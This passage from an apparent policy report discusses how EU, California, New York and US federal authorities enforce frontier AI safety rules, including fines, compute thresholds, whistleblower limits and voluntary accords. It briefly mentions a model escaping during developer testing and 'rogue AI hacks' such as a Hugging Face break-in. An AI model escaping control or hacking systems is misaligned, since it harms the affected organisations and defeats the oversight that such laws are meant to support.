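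Critics think a gentle start will be hard to reverse. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that information requests alone cannot enforce the Act. Christoph warns that gaps in compliance can become accepted practice, and that developers will notice if talks produce only vague assurances.

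The Commission also has a political reason not to enforce the rules. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are also American. If the AI Office doesn't pursue cases in the next few years, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it lacked staff or the Commission feared retaliation.

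The Commission's handling of OpenAI and Anthropic supports its approach so far, since it moved from voluntary documents to compulsory requests within about ten weeks of gaining the power to make them. Its decision not to send some developers formal requests is more worrying, because the public cannot tell whether a company in private dialogue is under closer supervision than its rivals or under hardly any. The Act offers a way to make dialogue visible, since if a developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding by formal decision.

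### California and New York

California requires more public disclosure than the EU, but its penalties are weaker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year. While SB 53 was still before the legislature, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described it as a "trust, but verify" approach. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

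California's AI safety law was weakened before it passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed the law's protections mainly to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who saw a model escape could have less protection, which is a serious weakness because the law depends so heavily on insiders.

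*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The reason is probably that the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Wiener told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. The attorney general did not neglect enforcement by bringing no case, since legislators had left the accident outside the law.

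An earlier dispute was closer to its core. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was unclear. The attorney general is not known to have taken any public action. The case shows that making developers publish frameworks lets outsiders check releases against promises, but that this check is limited because the developers write the promises themselves.

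Even a vigorous prosecutor could do little to deter a large developer under SB 53. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue can earn an extra $50 million by cutting a month of safety tests. Under the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue, or $600 million, a risk of punishment above about 8 per cent would make this unprofitable. Under SB 53, a single $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain. Compliance with SB 53 therefore depends mostly on fear of embarrassment, lawsuits from investors or customers, and the developers' own caution.

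California's officials don't appear hostile to SB 53. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces the law, has joined a state senator in proposing "speed limits" on AI development.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been tested. It requires faster incident reports than California's SB 53 and creates an office to oversee developers, but private citizens cannot sue under it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California has had the most time to apply such a law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in applying SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

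### Federal pressure on state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California continued to legislate, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance" as Governor Newsom considered another set of bills.

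An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress could override one, and a federal court could strike one down, but both would act in public. A threatened lawsuit may weaken a law less visibly. The first penalty under SB 53 would give a developer, perhaps with federal support, a reason to challenge the whole law. A state attorney general who expected to lose might leave the law on the books but not enforce it. Developers would go on publishing frameworks, but with less reason to follow them. There is no evidence that California has made this calculation, and Attorney General Bonta's support for stricter rules makes it less likely.

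### The White House Accord

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

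A company that misses the December date breaks no law and owes no fine. The administration could criticise the company or hold the failure against it when awarding contracts, but it could also move the date or say nothing. The first deadline is easy to meet on paper because companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so a company could name an auditor on time and give it little to do.

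An earlier promise shows how a company can miss such a deadline without any government penalising it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks before another summit in Paris the following February. Elon Musk's xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, published a draft in time and said it would finish within three months. It missed that date, as the Midas Project pointed out, and released the framework in August 2025.

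Other laws can make a voluntary promise partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission treats false public claims as deceptive, so a company that announced an audit it had not commissioned could face enforcement action. In California, a developer that wrote the Accord's commitments into its published framework would have to follow them under SB 53. Companies can avoid both risks by saying little, and the Accord gives the public no legal right to ask for more.

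### Thresholds that age

To decide which models were powerful enough to regulate, most legislators chose a threshold that companies can calculate. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

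As companies spend more on training, ordinary models cross fixed compute thresholds. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by mid-2025, before the duties took effect. As a result, a small enforcement office can end up spending its time on models that no longer raise much concern.

Developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose a dangerous model needs 4 × 10^26 operations today, and better methods halve that requirement every year. After *t* years the requirement is 4 × 10^26 ÷ 2^*t*, so it falls to California's threshold after two years and the EU's after a little over five. Once the requirement is below a threshold, a developer could train an equally dangerous model without crossing it. The halving rate is invented, but at any steady rate the lower threshold takes longer to become too high, though it covers more harmless models in the meantime.

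Legal wording also becomes outdated. SB 53's definition of a critical incident and the AI Act's focus on the market seem to be based on the assumption that danger begins when a product reaches users, but the accidents of 2026 began inside developers' tests.

The Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, and can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will also review the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, at least every two years. In California, the technology department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. An outdated threshold in California could result from legislators' inattention, which is closer to policy drift than to silent reversal. The Commission would have a weaker excuse, because its own officials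 can change the threshold. If they knew that dangerous models fell below it and left it unchanged for years, their inaction would be hard to distinguish from a decision to stop enforcing the rule.

### Postponement and inaction

The table applies the earlier tests for silent reversal to the main delays and gaps, and to two events that have not happened.

| Delay or gap | General? | Chosen? | Lasting? | Text in force? |
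|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EU powers over model developers until August 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, one year | Duties yes, fines not yet |
| Good-faith treatment for signatories of the EU code | Signatories only | Yes | No, one year | Yes |
| EU rules on high-risk AI systems put back to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | Yes | Until those dates | Postponed |
| No formal report on RubyGems | No, one incident | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
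| If the Commission quietly gave up on accidents during testing | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| If a company missed an Accord deadline | No, one company | Probably | Unknown | No legal text |

The first three were published postponements that developers could plan around. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported before the first year began that, until the Commission had its full powers, it would rely on alerts from its scientific panel. The Commission has also published the August 2027 compliance deadline for models on the market before August 2025. The EU's legislature passed, as an amendment, the change to the high-risk rules, which cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices.

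The good-faith policy came closest to non-enforcement. The AI Office promised that for a year it would not treat signatories of the code as violating the Act if they had not fully carried out their commitments immediately after signing. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, though not Meta, so the policy covered most of the leading developers while the Act's duties were in force. It was not a silent reversal because it had an end date and was public, so anyone could check whether the Commission began full enforcement on 2 August 2026, as it had said it would.

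That date is less clear-cut than it looks, because the Commission also said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", meaning that its private dialogues, which have no end date, would continue. If the AI Office were still responding to known violations with more talks in 2028, it would in effect have extended the grace period without publishing an extension. Annual published counts of the dialogues opened, the violations found and the formal decisions that followed would let outsiders see whether this was happening.
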